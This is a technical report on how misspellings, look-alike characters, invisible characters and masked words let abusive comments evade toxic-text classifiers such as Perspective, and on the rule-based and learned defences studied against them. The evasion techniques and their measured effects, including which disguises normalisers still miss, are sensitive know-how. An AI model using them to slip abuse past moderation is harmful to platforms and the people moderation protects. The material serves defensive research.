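# Defending toxic-text classifiers against disguised spelling

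## How toxic-text classifiers work and why disguised words get past them

A toxic-text classifier is a program that scores a comment for abuse, hate or insult and flags it when the score is high enough. News sites, forums and social networks use them to hold comments back or send them to human moderators. Some users get round these classifiers by changing the spelling of an insult. They double a letter, put a full stop inside the word, or swap a Latin letter for a Greek one that looks the same. A person can still read the result, but the classifier's score may fall sharply. This report calls such text disguised, though research papers call it obfuscated or perturbed. Clean text is text that nobody has altered on purpose, and it can include ordinary typos.

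Some defences rewrite a comment into standard spelling before it reaches the classifier, using fixed rules or a model trained to correct words. Others change the classifier, by training it on disguised examples or by giving it characters, bytes or letter shapes as input. More recently, researchers have also used large language models.

### From comment to score

Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw opened in 2017, has been the standard example of a toxic-text classifier for most of a decade. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Its last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective takes in one short text, without the conversation around it, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning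 to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive somebody out of the conversation, and lists further scores for insult, profanity, threat and other attributes.

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, describe the inside of a typical classifier. A tokeniser cuts the comment into units, the tokens x₁, …, x_T. Each token then becomes an embedding, which is a list of numbers that stands for it. A recurrent network reads the embeddings in order and produces one new vector per token, coloured by the words around it. The classifier pools these vectors into a single vector h, and a small network (an MLP) turns h into one number, which the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

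ŷ = σ(MLP(h))

Newer classifiers often replace the recurrent part with BERT, a network already trained on large amounts of text, but they still turn tokens into vectors and vectors into a score.

To turn the score into a decision, the software compares it with a threshold. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, the documentation of a plugin for comment sections, gives a default threshold of 0.8, above which the software rejects a comment. Kurita and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 (defined below) on their training data. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more insults. No threshold is a natural choice, because a Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten readers would object. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the scores match neither annotator agreement nor severity, and that researchers often don't report the threshold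 they chose.

### Recall, precision, F1 and AUC

The invented counts below are for a classifier with a fixed threshold, run on 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. In the right-hand column, the toxic comments are disguised and nothing else has changed.

| | All text clean | Toxic comments disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Toxic and missed | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless and flagged | 60 | 60 |
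| Harmless and passed | 840 | 840 |

Recall, the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, falls from 90/100 = 0.90 to 60/100 = 0.60. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, falls from 90/150 = 0.60 to 60/120 = 0.50, although the classifier still flags the same 60 harmless comments. F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), is 2PR/(P + R) and falls from 0.72 to about 0.55.

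AUC needs no threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment (90,000 pairs here) in which the toxic comment has the higher score. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. Because AUC measures only ranking, it is a poor way to detect the effect of disguised spelling. An insult whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.4 is no longer caught by a threshold of 0.5, but 0.4 may still be higher than the score of nearly every harmless comment, so AUC barely changes. When Kurita and colleagues disguised the spelling of toxic words, the recall of a BERT classifier fell from 0.914 to 0.608, while its AUC fell only from 0.974 to 0.911. Recall is therefore more useful for a platform that has already set its threshold.

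Three datasets supply many of the published numbers:

- Jigsaw 2018 holds about 215,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages with crowd workers' labels; 9.5% are toxic.
- Civil Comments, which Jigsaw released for a 2019 competition (hence "Jigsaw 2019" in some papers), holds about 1.8 million comments from news sites, with the share of up to ten annotators who called each one toxic.
- OffensEval 2019 holds 13,240 training tweets and 860 test tweets; a third are offensive.

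The datasets' different shares of toxic text matter when comparing results. A classifier with the same recall and false-alarm rate on both datasets will have higher precision, and so higher F1, on OffensEval than on Jigsaw 2018, because a larger share of OffensEval's text is toxic.

None of the three is a collection of naturally occurring disguises. Kurita and colleagues note that no filter was in place when people wrote the comments in the data they used, so the writers had little reason to hide anything. Researchers therefore generate disguises by program or, less often, ask people to write them, and they keep the original labels. Keeping the labels assumes that an insult is still insulting when disguised. Kurita and colleagues tested this by having ten readers rate original or altered versions of 200 comments, and found no significant difference in perceived toxicity.

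### What a tokeniser does to one changed letter

Take the comment "you are an idiot" and double one letter, which gives "idiiot". What reaches the classifier depends on the tokeniser.

| Tokeniser | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | idiot | (unknown word) |
| Word-piece | idiot | id + ii + ot |
| Character-level | i, d, i, o, t | i, d, i, i, o, t |

The word-piece split is illustrative, since each vocabulary cuts differently.

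A word-level tokeniser has a fixed list of words, each with its own embedding. During training, the classifier learns to associate the embedding of "idiot" with toxicity. "Idiiot" is not on the list, so the tokeniser replaces it with the same unknown token it uses for rare surnames and foreign words, and the classifier loses that signal. Kurita and colleagues tested classifiers on Jigsaw 2018 after disguising toxic words and adding distractors (harmless words that dilute the score). The recall of their simplest classifier, a word-based logistic regression, fell from 0.822 to 0.344.

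Word-piece tokenisers exist partly to avoid unknown words. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers build their vocabularies. Byte-pair encoding starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. WordPiece, the method behind BERT's tokeniser, picks the merges that make the training text most probable. Common words end up as single pieces, while rare strings, including misspellings, break into several. Most of the tokenisers that *TokSuite* examines lose the familiar word in "capitall", an old spelling of "capital", by cutting it into "capit" and "all", while a multilingual BERT tokeniser keeps "capital" and adds a separate "l".

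When a tokeniser splits "idiiot" into "id", "ii" and "ot", each piece has an embedding learned from other contexts. The vector for "id", for example, is shaped by text about things like identity cards. Nothing in the lookup table connects the pieces with "idiot", so the network could make the connection only if its training data included similar fragments. A character-level tokeniser adds one extra "i" and leaves the other characters unchanged, but the network then has more work to do because it must build every word from letters.

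Tao, Friedland and Kong measured how much an edit disturbs the token sequence in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026). With a tenth of the text corrupted, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. They also trained one character-level network and three word-piece networks with the same recipe, then replaced a tenth of the characters at random. On a test of sentence similarity, the character-level network kept 70% of its clean performance and the word-piece networks kept 49 to 55%. Because the recipe was the same, this comparison isolates the tokeniser as a cause of the loss. But the noise was random and the task was not toxicity detection, so the figures are weak evidence of how much recall a toxic-text classifier would lose.

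Fragmentation is only part of the cause. Tao and colleagues found that, for the same number of disturbed tokens, a word edit moves the representation about three times as far as a character edit. A misspelling that happens to be another real word can also mislead a model without any fragmentation. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models answered wrongly, even though both words are single tokens.

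Ordinary typos do less harm than these mechanisms might suggest, because they can occur in any word. Someone trying to evade the classifier disguises the word that the toxicity score depends on, and a short comment may contain no other evidence of toxicity.

### Kinds of disguise, and which ones can be undone

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) sorts character edits into swapping, scrambling, deleting, inserting and replacing. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) uses names closer to what users do: look-alike substitution, bogus segmentation (dots, commas or blanks inside a word) and letter repetition. It is useful for a defender to know whether each disguise loses information. A disguise is exactly reversible if some rule turns every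 disguised string back into its original and leaves every clean string unchanged. Leaving clean strings unchanged is the harder condition to meet.

| What happens to the string | Example | Can a rule undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion of visible characters | idi.ot, idiiot | Usually, with a word list; some dots and double letters belong there |
| Deletion | idot | No; the missing letter is a guess |
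| Swapping or scrambling | idoit | The letters survive and their order does not |
| Look-alike substitution | Greek omicron for "o" | Nearly always, with a table; "1" may stand for "i" or "l" |
| Invisible characters | zero-width space inside the word | Yes, in English |
| Splitting or joining words | i d i o t, anidiot | The letters survive and the word boundaries do not |
| Masking | id**t | No; only the length and the other letters remain |

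Removing invisible characters comes closest to the ideal, because English text loses nothing when they are all deleted. Deleting them damages clean Farsi text, where, as Altıntaş and colleagues note, zero-width characters have a legitimate role in how letters join. Replacing look-alike characters can fail when a character could stand for more than one letter, or when a comment really does contain Greek.

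*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports how well cleaning disguised text restored the performance of nine detectors in a neighbouring field, the detection of AI-written text. With a narrow, curated set of cleaning rules, the detectors recovered 100% of their detection rate on undisguised text for zero-width characters, 86 to 104% for look-alikes, and 0 to 92% for whitespace disguises. A broader set of rules raised the whitespace figures to 92% or more, but it also increased false alarms on clean human writing for four of the nine detectors.

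Deletion and masking remove letters, so undoing them means guessing the original word from a dictionary or from context. The guess is often easy. If enough people use a masked spelling, a classifier can also learn it like any other word. In the word list that Kurita and colleagues drew from Civil Comments, several swear words with asterisks in them rank among the 100 tokens most strongly tied to toxicity. The hard cases are disguises that are also innocent words. "Duck" can stand in for a profanity or mean a bird, and only the rest of the sentence shows which.

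A disguise that destroys less of a word can cause more classifier errors. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports the share of wrong predictions by type of disguise for a Korean classifier trained on disguised examples. Respellings that keep the pronunciation had the lowest error, 0.27. The error was 0.35 for changes to spacing and syllable structure and 0.36 for inserted symbols and emojis, even though inserting a symbol removes no letters. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, also still sometimes misses words disguised with inserted spaces, look-alike characters, or digits in place of letters.

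### The 2017 demonstration against Perspective

The weakness became widely known within weeks of Perspective's launch. For *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) typed altered versions of nine phrases into the service's public demonstration page on February 24, 2017. The phrases were Jigsaw's own samples, on climate change, Brexit and the US election. The researchers could see only the scores, not the model or its training data. They doubled a letter, swapped two letters, put a dot inside a word or spaced a word out. These edits lowered the toxicity scores from between 79 and 91% to between 2 and 20%. "It's stupid and wrong" fell from 89 to 17% when two letters in "stupid" were swapped. An edit that worked in one phrase usually worked in others.

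Perspective also made the opposite error, rating harmless text as toxic. The same phrases with "not" inserted, such as "It's not stupid and wrong", still scored between 65 and 84%. Together, the two results suggest that the model relied heavily on whether particular words were present.

Nine hand-picked phrases can show that disguised words get past the service, but not how often. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano then tested 24 comments from the same website, with 1,000 random variants of each, at a lighter and a heavier level of disguise. The average score of the variants fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the lighter level and for 22 at the heavier. With a cut-off of 0.75, all but one would have passed as harmless. Nine years after the demonstration, *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that the service had not significantly improved, though the paper's own experiments tested negation,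 not spelling.

### Two tests for a defence

Hosseini and colleagues suggested training the model on altered spellings, running a spell checker first, or temporarily blocking users who keep failing the filter. They doubted that anyone could train on every variant of every word, and they warned that a spell checker might add false alarms. Those two doubts set the standard for every later defence, which has to bring recall on disguised text back towards its clean level without lowering performance on clean text.

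The first test means little without the second, because lowering the threshold can recover recall without any defence, but it also wrongly flags more harmless comments. A fair comparison therefore holds either the threshold or the false-alarm rate fixed. Clean text also far outnumbers disguised text on most platforms. If 100 of 10,000 comments are disguised, a defence that wrongly flags an additional 1% of clean comments adds 99 false alarms, nearly as many as there are disguised comments.

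## Undoing disguises with rules before classification

Normalisers are programs that rewrite a comment before classification. The simplest use fixed rules: tables of characters, patterns for separators and lists of words. They need no training and don't change the classifier, so one normaliser can serve several classifiers. When a new disguise spreads, a developer writes and tests one more function. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov point out in *Adversarial Text Normalization* (2022) that retraining the classifier instead would mean gathering examples and redeploying it. They compare rule-based normalisation to the standard computer security precaution of cleaning up user input before using it.

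### One sentence through five steps

The table traces the sentence "you silly clown, you rotten daft idiot", with a different disguise on each insulting word. [zw] stands for a zero-width space, which takes up no room on the screen, and [ο] is a Greek omicron.

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Disguised comment | you sil[zw]ly cl[ο]wn, you r.o.t.t.e.n d a f t i###t |
| 1. Remove invisible characters | you silly cl[ο]wn, you r.o.t.t.e.n d a f t i###t |
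| 2. Map look-alikes to standard letters | you silly clown, you r.o.t.t.e.n d a f t i###t |
| 3. Strip alternating separators | you silly clown, you rotten d a f t i###t |
| 4. Rejoin split letters | you silly clown, you rotten daft i###t |
| 5. Match masked words against a list | you silly clown, you rotten daft idiot |

Step 1, deleting invisible characters, is the easiest to program. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, labels these characters "default ignorable", and the normaliser deletes every character with that label. In Persian, this can change a word's meaning. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a word that means "a letter" with a zero-width character inside it and "names of" without it. It advises allowing such characters in usernames and other identifiers only where the script needs them. A normaliser can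 likewise delete them between Latin letters and keep them between Persian ones.

### Mapping look-alikes to standard letters

Most programming languages have a built-in function for Unicode normalisation, which picks one encoding where Unicode has several for what a reader would call the same character. This is a different problem from the one in step 2. Unicode often has such duplicates, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence between them. Canonically equivalent sequences stand for the same abstract character and should always look the same. For example, "Ç" can be a single character or a "C" followed by a cedilla. Compatibility equivalents also stand for the same abstract character but may look different, like a plain H and the bold H of mathematical notation. The form called NFC merges only canonical equivalents, while NFKC merges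 both kinds and so turns ornamental alphabets and full-width letters back into plain text.

Neither form changes the omicron in "clown", because omicron and "o" are look-alike letters from different alphabets and are not equivalent in either sense. "Cl0wn" with a zero is also unchanged, because normalisation never alters text that contains only ASCII characters (the basic letters, digits and symbols of an English keyboard).

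For look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium publishes a separate list, the confusables table. Each line pairs a character with a prototype, such as the Cyrillic "с" with the Latin "c". To compare two strings, a program computes a "skeleton" for each one. In the simplest case, for text that runs from left to right, it

1. splits accented letters into a base letter and an accent,
2. deletes the invisible characters,
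3. replaces every character with its prototype, and
4. splits accented letters again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical.

In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a developer who blogs as paultendo measured how much of this table NFKC already covers. About 1,400 single characters in the table map to a Latin letter or digit. NFKC turns 766 of them into plain text, leaves 605 (43%) as look-alikes, and turns the other 31 into a different character from the one in the table. For example, the long s of old books, "ſ", becomes "s" under NFKC but "f" under the table, so a normaliser that applied the table first would turn "ſilly" into "filly". Running NFKC first avoids this.

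The table also needs pruning before anyone uses it to rewrite comments, because it was made to compare names. It maps the capital "I" and the digit "1" to a small "l", and zero to a capital "O". "Idiot" at the start of a sentence would become "ldiot", which a classifier may recognise no better than a deliberate disguise. The table also maps "m" to "rn". In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, paultendo reports that one chat server dropped that entry to reduce false matches between nicknames. A normaliser for English comments can avoid most of this damage by keeping only entries that map a non-ASCII character to a Latin letter.

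NFKC loses information too. It turns "2⁵" into "25", and the Unicode Consortium warns that it "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". The loss matters less for moderation if the software shows readers the original comment and gives the rewritten copy only to the classifier.

### Separators, split letters and masked words

For steps 3 and 4, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues at Facebook and New York University wrote a rule called the Alternating Characters Defense, which they describe in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*. The rule first joins neighbouring single-character fragments throughout the comment, so that "d a f t" becomes "daft". It then looks for words in which about half the characters are neither letters nor digits. If every second character in such a word is the same symbol, the rule removes that symbol. It skips words of fewer than three characters,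 because the symbol has to appear at least twice to count as a pattern.

Users also scatter different punctuation marks irregularly through a word. To undo this, Bitton and colleagues' program counts the marks inside each word, ignoring any at the beginning or end. It leaves a word alone if the word looks like a web address or if the count is below a threshold, which can be set high enough to spare words like "don't". Otherwise, it replaces the marks with spaces and joins the resulting single letters.

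These rules can interfere with ordinary words and with each other. Joining single letters turns "what a d a f t idea" into "what adaft idea", because the article "a" is also a single letter. Taken literally, both separator rules could also reduce "i###t" to "it" before step 5 can match it. The worked example assumes a stricter rule, which removes a symbol only if letters and symbols alternate throughout the word. A normaliser with a looser rule should match masked words first.

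For masked words, Bitton and colleagues listed toxic terms that users commonly censor, based on content that users had flagged. Each term has a pattern that keeps its length and its first and last letters but allows a punctuation mark in place of any letter between them. "I###t" fits "idiot". It would also fit "input", but "input" is not on the list. The pattern as described would miss "k***" for "kill", one of the paper's examples of censorship, because the last letter is masked.

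### Matching by weighted edit distance

None of the five steps repairs "idiiot" or "idoit". Approximate matching can, by measuring how far each word in a comment is from each word on a list. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters that turns one string into the other. "Idiiot" is at distance 1 from "idiot". If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of the comment's word a and the first j characters of the listed word b, a program can build the answer up from shorter pieces:

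D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + delete(aᵢ), D(i, j−1) + insert(bⱼ), D(i−1, j−1) + replace(aᵢ, bⱼ) }

In the plain version, every deletion, insertion or replacement adds 1 to the edit distance, and keeping an identical character adds 0. To compare a word of n letters with one of m letters, the program fills in a grid of about n × m cells. It has to do this for every pair of words, which *Impact Of Content Features For Automatic Online Abuse Detection* (2017) notes takes a lot of computation when the dictionary is large.

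Plain edit distance counts all character replacements equally, so it is poor at telling a disguised word from a different word. "Idi0t" is one edit from "idiot", and so is "idiom". *Detecting Homoglyph Attacks with a Siamese Neural Network* (2018) describes the same problem with program names. A filter that flags names within two edits of *iexplore.exe*, to catch malware imitating it, also flags the legitimate *explorer.exe*.

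The remedy is to give less weight to the edits that undo likely disguises. Suppose that replacing "0" with "o", deleting a dot or deleting a repeated letter adds 0.1 to the distance, and every other edit adds 1. (These weights are invented for the example.) Then "i.di0t" is at distance 0.2 from "idiot" and "idiom" is at distance 1, so a limit of 0.5 separates them. Rojas Galeano built a filter of this kind in *On Obstructing Obscenity Obfuscation* (2017). *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) traces his method to sequence alignment in genomics, which lines up DNA strings that differ by insertions, deletions and substitutions. The filter needs only a list of plain words. It searches the running text for each of them, so a space inside a word does not hide it.

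Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano placed the filter in front of Perspective and tested it on the disguised variants of 24 comments described earlier. Whenever the filter found a listed word in disguise, it substituted the plain spelling before Perspective scored the comment. At the lighter level of disguise, the average score returned to within 0.03 of the original for 21 of the 24 comments, and the largest remaining gap was 0.15. At the heavier level, it did so for 20 comments, and the largest gap was 0.26. Even with a cut-off of 0.7, all 24 comments would have been classified as toxic based on their average scores. Processing took nearly twice as long because each comment passed through two web services.

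The test conditions favored the filter. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built its word list by scoring each word of the same 24 comments with Perspective and keeping those above 0.5, so the list contained the original of every disguised word. They generated the disguises with the scheme from the 2017 work that introduced the filter, and they ran no harmless comments through it. The experiment shows that approximate matching can restore a known word from a known kind of disguise, but it doesn't show how many harmless words a filter with a general list would rewrite.

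### Ten kinds of disguise on Facebook posts

Bhalerao and colleagues tested rules on a larger scale, though their classifier detected engagement bait, meaning posts with requests to like, share or comment. They identified ten kinds of disguise in public Facebook posts. The Alternating Characters Defense handles three: the same symbol, ordinary spaces or zero-width spaces between all the letters. Unicode Canonicalization handles two more by mapping look-alikes to ASCII using the Unicode table and replacing 38 combinations of symbols that resemble a letter, such as "/\\" for "A". The researchers relied on how the classifier represents words to handle the other five: stray punctuation, random spaces, neighbouring keys, swapped letters, and repeated or missing vowels.

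They trained each classifier on 5,000 or 10,000 posts and tested it on clean and disguised posts. To make the disguised posts, a program altered every word longer than two characters, choosing one of the ten kinds of disguise at random. Most of the classifiers used FastText, which builds a word's embedding from the character sequences it contains, so even an unknown word gets one. These classifiers averaged the embeddings in a post and applied logistic regression.

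| Classifier | Clean AUC | Disguised AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FastText, 10,000 posts | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| FastText, 10,000 posts, with rules | 0.792 | 0.751 |
| FastText, 5,000 posts | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| FastText, 5,000 posts, with rules | 0.763 | 0.723 |
| FastText, adversarial training | 0.786 | 0.649 |
| FastText, adversarial training, with rules | 0.787 | 0.750 |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT, with rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |
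| Continuous Word2Vec, with rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |

With 10,000 posts, disguised spelling lowered FastText's AUC by 0.155. The rules restored 0.116 of that, about three quarters, without lowering its AUC on clean text. For BERT, they restored only 0.037 of the 0.101 lost.

Adversarial training, which adds disguised posts to the training data, helped far less than the rules. When Bhalerao and colleagues trained FastText on 5,000 ordinary and 5,000 disguised posts, its AUC on disguised text was 0.649, against 0.635 without the disguised posts. With the rules in place, adversarial training added nothing (0.750 against 0.751). A plausible reason is that the rules turn thousands of variants into one spelling, while a training set of this size contains only a few of them. The comparison used a simple model and a small training set, so it does not show how well adversarial training would work in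 a large network.

Continuous Word2Vec, the researchers' own method for the remaining five disguises, gives similarly spelt words similar embeddings. It starts by grouping the vocabulary into clusters of similar spelling and picking one word at random from each, which gave about 385 index words. Any other word then gets a "spelling vector", a list of its similarities to the index words. The similarity between two different words is

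s(a, b) = min(length of a, length of b) / L(a, b)

where L is the Levenshtein distance. (If the words are identical, s is twice their length.) With "pilot" as an index word, "idiot" and "idiiot" both score 5/3, so that entry of the spelling vector doesn't change when someone doubles the letter. Finally, a small neural network learns to predict the spelling vectors of nearby words in a post from the spelling vector of the current word. The first layer of the trained network converts any spelling vector into an embedding of 200 numbers that reflects both spelling and context.

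As intended, the distance between the Continuous Word2Vec embeddings of dictionary words correlated with Levenshtein distance (0.77, compared with 0.05 for FastText). Swapping letters or replacing them with neighbouring keys moved these embeddings less than FastText's, but inserting random spaces moved them more. Continuous Word2Vec was a weak classifier, however. Its AUC fell by only 0.031 on disguised posts, the smallest drop in the table, but its AUC on clean posts was the lowest, at 0.704. FastText with rules scored 0.751 even on disguised posts.

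These results are hard to translate into recall on abusive comments. The study reports only AUC, not recall at a fixed threshold. It also disguises almost every word, which is much harsher than disguising a single insult. The same team designed both the disguises and the rules, so no test disguise came from outside the team's list.

### Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer

Bitton and colleagues worked on hate speech, which is closer to toxicity. Their Adversarial Text Normalizer deals with three kinds of disguise: characters inserted into a word, characters replaced by look-alikes, and censored words. It uses only string operations, because they judged that any rule requiring an understanding of words would take too much computing time. One server can process about 77 texts a second, so a platform would need about 75 servers to handle Perspective's peak load of about 5,800 requests a second.

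The researchers tested the normaliser with five hate-speech classifiers from an earlier project, *Learning from the Worst*. These classifiers had already gone through adversarial training, in which people repeatedly wrote examples to fool a model and developers retrained the model on them. A program disguised the project's own test set of 4,120 examples and 2,563 examples from HateCheck, a suite of test cases for hate-speech classifiers. The figures below are averages over the five classifiers, calculated from the raw scores in the paper's appendix. Each cell gives the score without and then with the normaliser.

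| Disguise | *Learning from the Worst* | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 → 74.2 | 46.5 → 46.5 |
| Zero-width characters | 46.5 → 74.3 | 12.1 → 46.5 |
| Ornamental fonts | 49.9 → 73.6 | 25.1 → 46.0 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 55.5 → 73.5 | 37.2 → 46.3 |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 → 57.9 | 25.8 → 38.7 |
| Inserted whitespace | 48.3 → 51.7 | 17.4 → 33.2 |
| Keyboard look-alikes ("@" for "a") | 53.9 → 54.2 | 44.8 → 44.8 |
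| Typos | 59.6 → 59.6 | 42.4 → 42.3 |
| Split words | 57.2 → 57.5 | 43.8 → 43.3 |
| Merged words | 71.7 → 71.7 | 46.4 → 46.4 |

The appendix does not name the metric, and none of its HateCheck scores exceeds 50, so each score is best compared with the score for undisguised text in the same column.

The normaliser almost eliminated the effect of disguises that a table can reverse. Zero-width characters, ornamental fonts and Unicode look-alikes had lowered the classifiers' scores by between 19 and 28 points on *Learning from the Worst*, and the normaliser brought them back to within a point of the original average. On the same test set, it recovered less than half of the loss from inserted punctuation and barely an eighth of the loss from inserted whitespace. One classifier's score fell by 1.27 points when the normaliser treated whitespace. Bitton and colleagues suggest that the normaliser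 had removed some of the extra spaces and left others.

Surprisingly, the table shows that the normaliser barely helped with keyboard look-alikes on *Learning from the Worst*. They lowered performance by 20 points, and the normaliser recovered only 0.3. The paper lists look-alikes under character replacement, which the normaliser supports, but its example of normalised text still reads "Th!s is @ugmented tex7".

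Individual classifiers sometimes gained more than the average. The largest gain on HateCheck was 48.89 points, for a classifier whose score had dropped to 0.58 because of zero-width characters. On *Learning from the Worst*, the paper's text gives a maximum gain of 11.95 points for inserted punctuation and whitespace, but the appendix lists a gain of 14.17, from 49.23 to 63.40.

The normaliser did little harm to results on undisguised text. It changed no hate-speech classifier's score by more than 0.25 points. In a second task, judging whether one statement follows from another, the largest loss on undisguised text was about 0.6 points, and the same three disguises were again the easiest to reverse. However, all of these datasets are in English, so they don't test the normaliser on comments in other languages, which a look-alike table is most likely to damage.

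Bitton and colleagues also tested the normaliser against a red team, security specialists who look for weaknesses by acting as attackers. The team wrote and altered 98 hateful texts. In the first half of the session they used tricks they had seen online, and in the second half they could read the normaliser's code. On these texts the five classifiers averaged 39.5% without the normaliser and 41.3% with it. Individual classifiers gained between 0.7 and 3.5 points.

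A gain of 1.8 points does not support the paper's claim of sufficient robustness against adaptive attackers, people who know the defence and work around it. The paper also does not score the two halves of the session separately, so readers cannot tell how much the code helped the attackers. Many of the texts contained typos and keyboard look-alikes, which the normaliser left unchanged even when nobody was trying to beat it. Others had repeated letters or replaced words with emojis. Bitton and colleagues recommend using a normaliser for changes to characters and retraining the classifier for changes to meaning.

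### Where rules fail

A substitution table gives each symbol one reading, but "1" can stand for "i" or "l", or it can be an actual number, as in "1 clown". A program can try every reading and keep the ones that produce a word on a list, but each symbol with two possible readings doubles the number of candidates. Replacing combinations of symbols is even riskier. For example, Facebook's rules replace "()" with "o", which would turn the programming term "print()" into "printo".

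Innocent words can contain a listed term. A filter that looks for "twit" anywhere in a word will find it in "Twitter". Requiring a whole-word match solves that case, but a filter that ignores spaces to catch "t w i t" may find the same letters in "but with". Words can also resemble a listed term without containing it. Bhalerao and colleagues counted 26 entries in an English dictionary that are one letter away from "like". A correction rule that doesn't use context has to choose among such words by spelling alone.

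Writing in other scripts causes a different kind of false alarm. The Unicode Consortium warns that a simple check against the confusables table will flag many legitimate strings in Latin or Cyrillic, because the table contains so many pairs of letters from the two scripts. A normaliser that replaced every Cyrillic look-alike would turn a Russian comment into a mixture of two alphabets. It is safer to replace letters only in words that mix scripts, like "clown" with one Greek letter. This leaves ordinary Russian words unchanged, but it misses an English word spelt entirely with Cyrillic look-alikes.

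Tables made for Latin letters also do little against disguises in other writing systems. Korean writers can replace a consonant or vowel inside a syllable with one that sounds similar, and *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* describes these changes with separate substitution dictionaries. Not every disguised text is abusive. Bhalerao and colleagues caution that some people alter their spelling to protect themselves from surveillance under repressive governments, and a normaliser exposes them too.

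Finally, somebody has to notice a disguise before there can be a rule for it. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo compared 23,317 characters across 230 fonts and found 793 Latin look-alikes missing from the official table. Those can be added to the table, but phonetic respellings are harder to list. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes users of the gaming platform who sent a word again in a phonetic spelling after the chat filter masked it. Such spellings use ordinary letters, so steps 1 to 4 have nothing to remove or replace, and the new spelling may be several edits away from the listed word.

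## Correcting misspelled words with a learned model

Rules and word lists cover only what a developer has put into them, whereas a learned corrector learns from examples. Developers take ordinary text, use a program to misspell it and train a network to recover the original words. The original text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label comments as toxic or harmless. Like a rule-based normaliser, the corrector processes text before the classifier does.

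### First letter, last letter and an unordered middle

Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) based *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* on the observation that people can read scrambled words fairly easily if the first and last letters stay in place. Their network therefore receives each word as its first letter, its last letter, and a count of the letters in between, without their order.

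| Spelling | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | i | d, i, o | t |
| idoit | i | d, i, o | t |
| idiiot | i | d, i, i, o | t |
| idot | i | d, o | t |

The network receives the same input for "idoit" and "idiot", so swapping inner letters has no effect. Doubling or dropping a letter changes only one of the letter counts in that input.

A recurrent network reads these descriptions in order. At each position, it assigns a probability to every word in a fixed vocabulary, and the corrector outputs the most probable one. Training raises the probability of the original word.

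Sakaguchi and colleagues misspelled every word of four or more letters in a standard collection of English sentences. Their network recovered 99.0% of scrambled words, 96.7% of words with an extra letter and 85.7% of words with a missing letter. Enchant, a widely used spell checker, recovered 57.2%, 88.5% and 37.0%, respectively. Missing letters were the hardest for both, since "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss".

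### What to do with unknown words

The network can output only the 10,000 words in its vocabulary. For any other word it predicts "unknown", and the designer has to decide what the classifier should receive instead. This matters for moderation because an insult may be too rare or too new to be in the vocabulary.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, placed a version of this network in front of several classifiers and compared three ways of handling unknown words:

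- Pass-through leaves the word as the user typed it.
- Neutral back-off replaces it with "a", a word that says little about the right label.
- Background back-off asks a second network with a larger vocabulary.

They trained the main network on 8,544 film reviews and the background network on about 54,000 others, with a vocabulary of 78,470 words. When a program misspelled nearly every longer word in the test reviews, the corrector with background back-off got 6.9% of words wrong. The error rate was 10.2% with pass-through, 10.6% with neutral back-off and 11.2% for After the Deadline, the best free spell checker they found. The background network alone got 8.7% wrong, so the small specialised vocabulary helped with common words and the large one with rare words.

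### Protecting a sentiment classifier

Pruthi and colleagues then tested whether the corrector protected a BERT classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. A program simulated the attacker by swapping, deleting or inserting inner letters, or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. It tried every possible single edit, stopping if one changed the classifier's answer. For two edits, it kept the most damaging first edit and searched for a second. The figures below are percentages of reviews classified correctly.

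| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random misspellings | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
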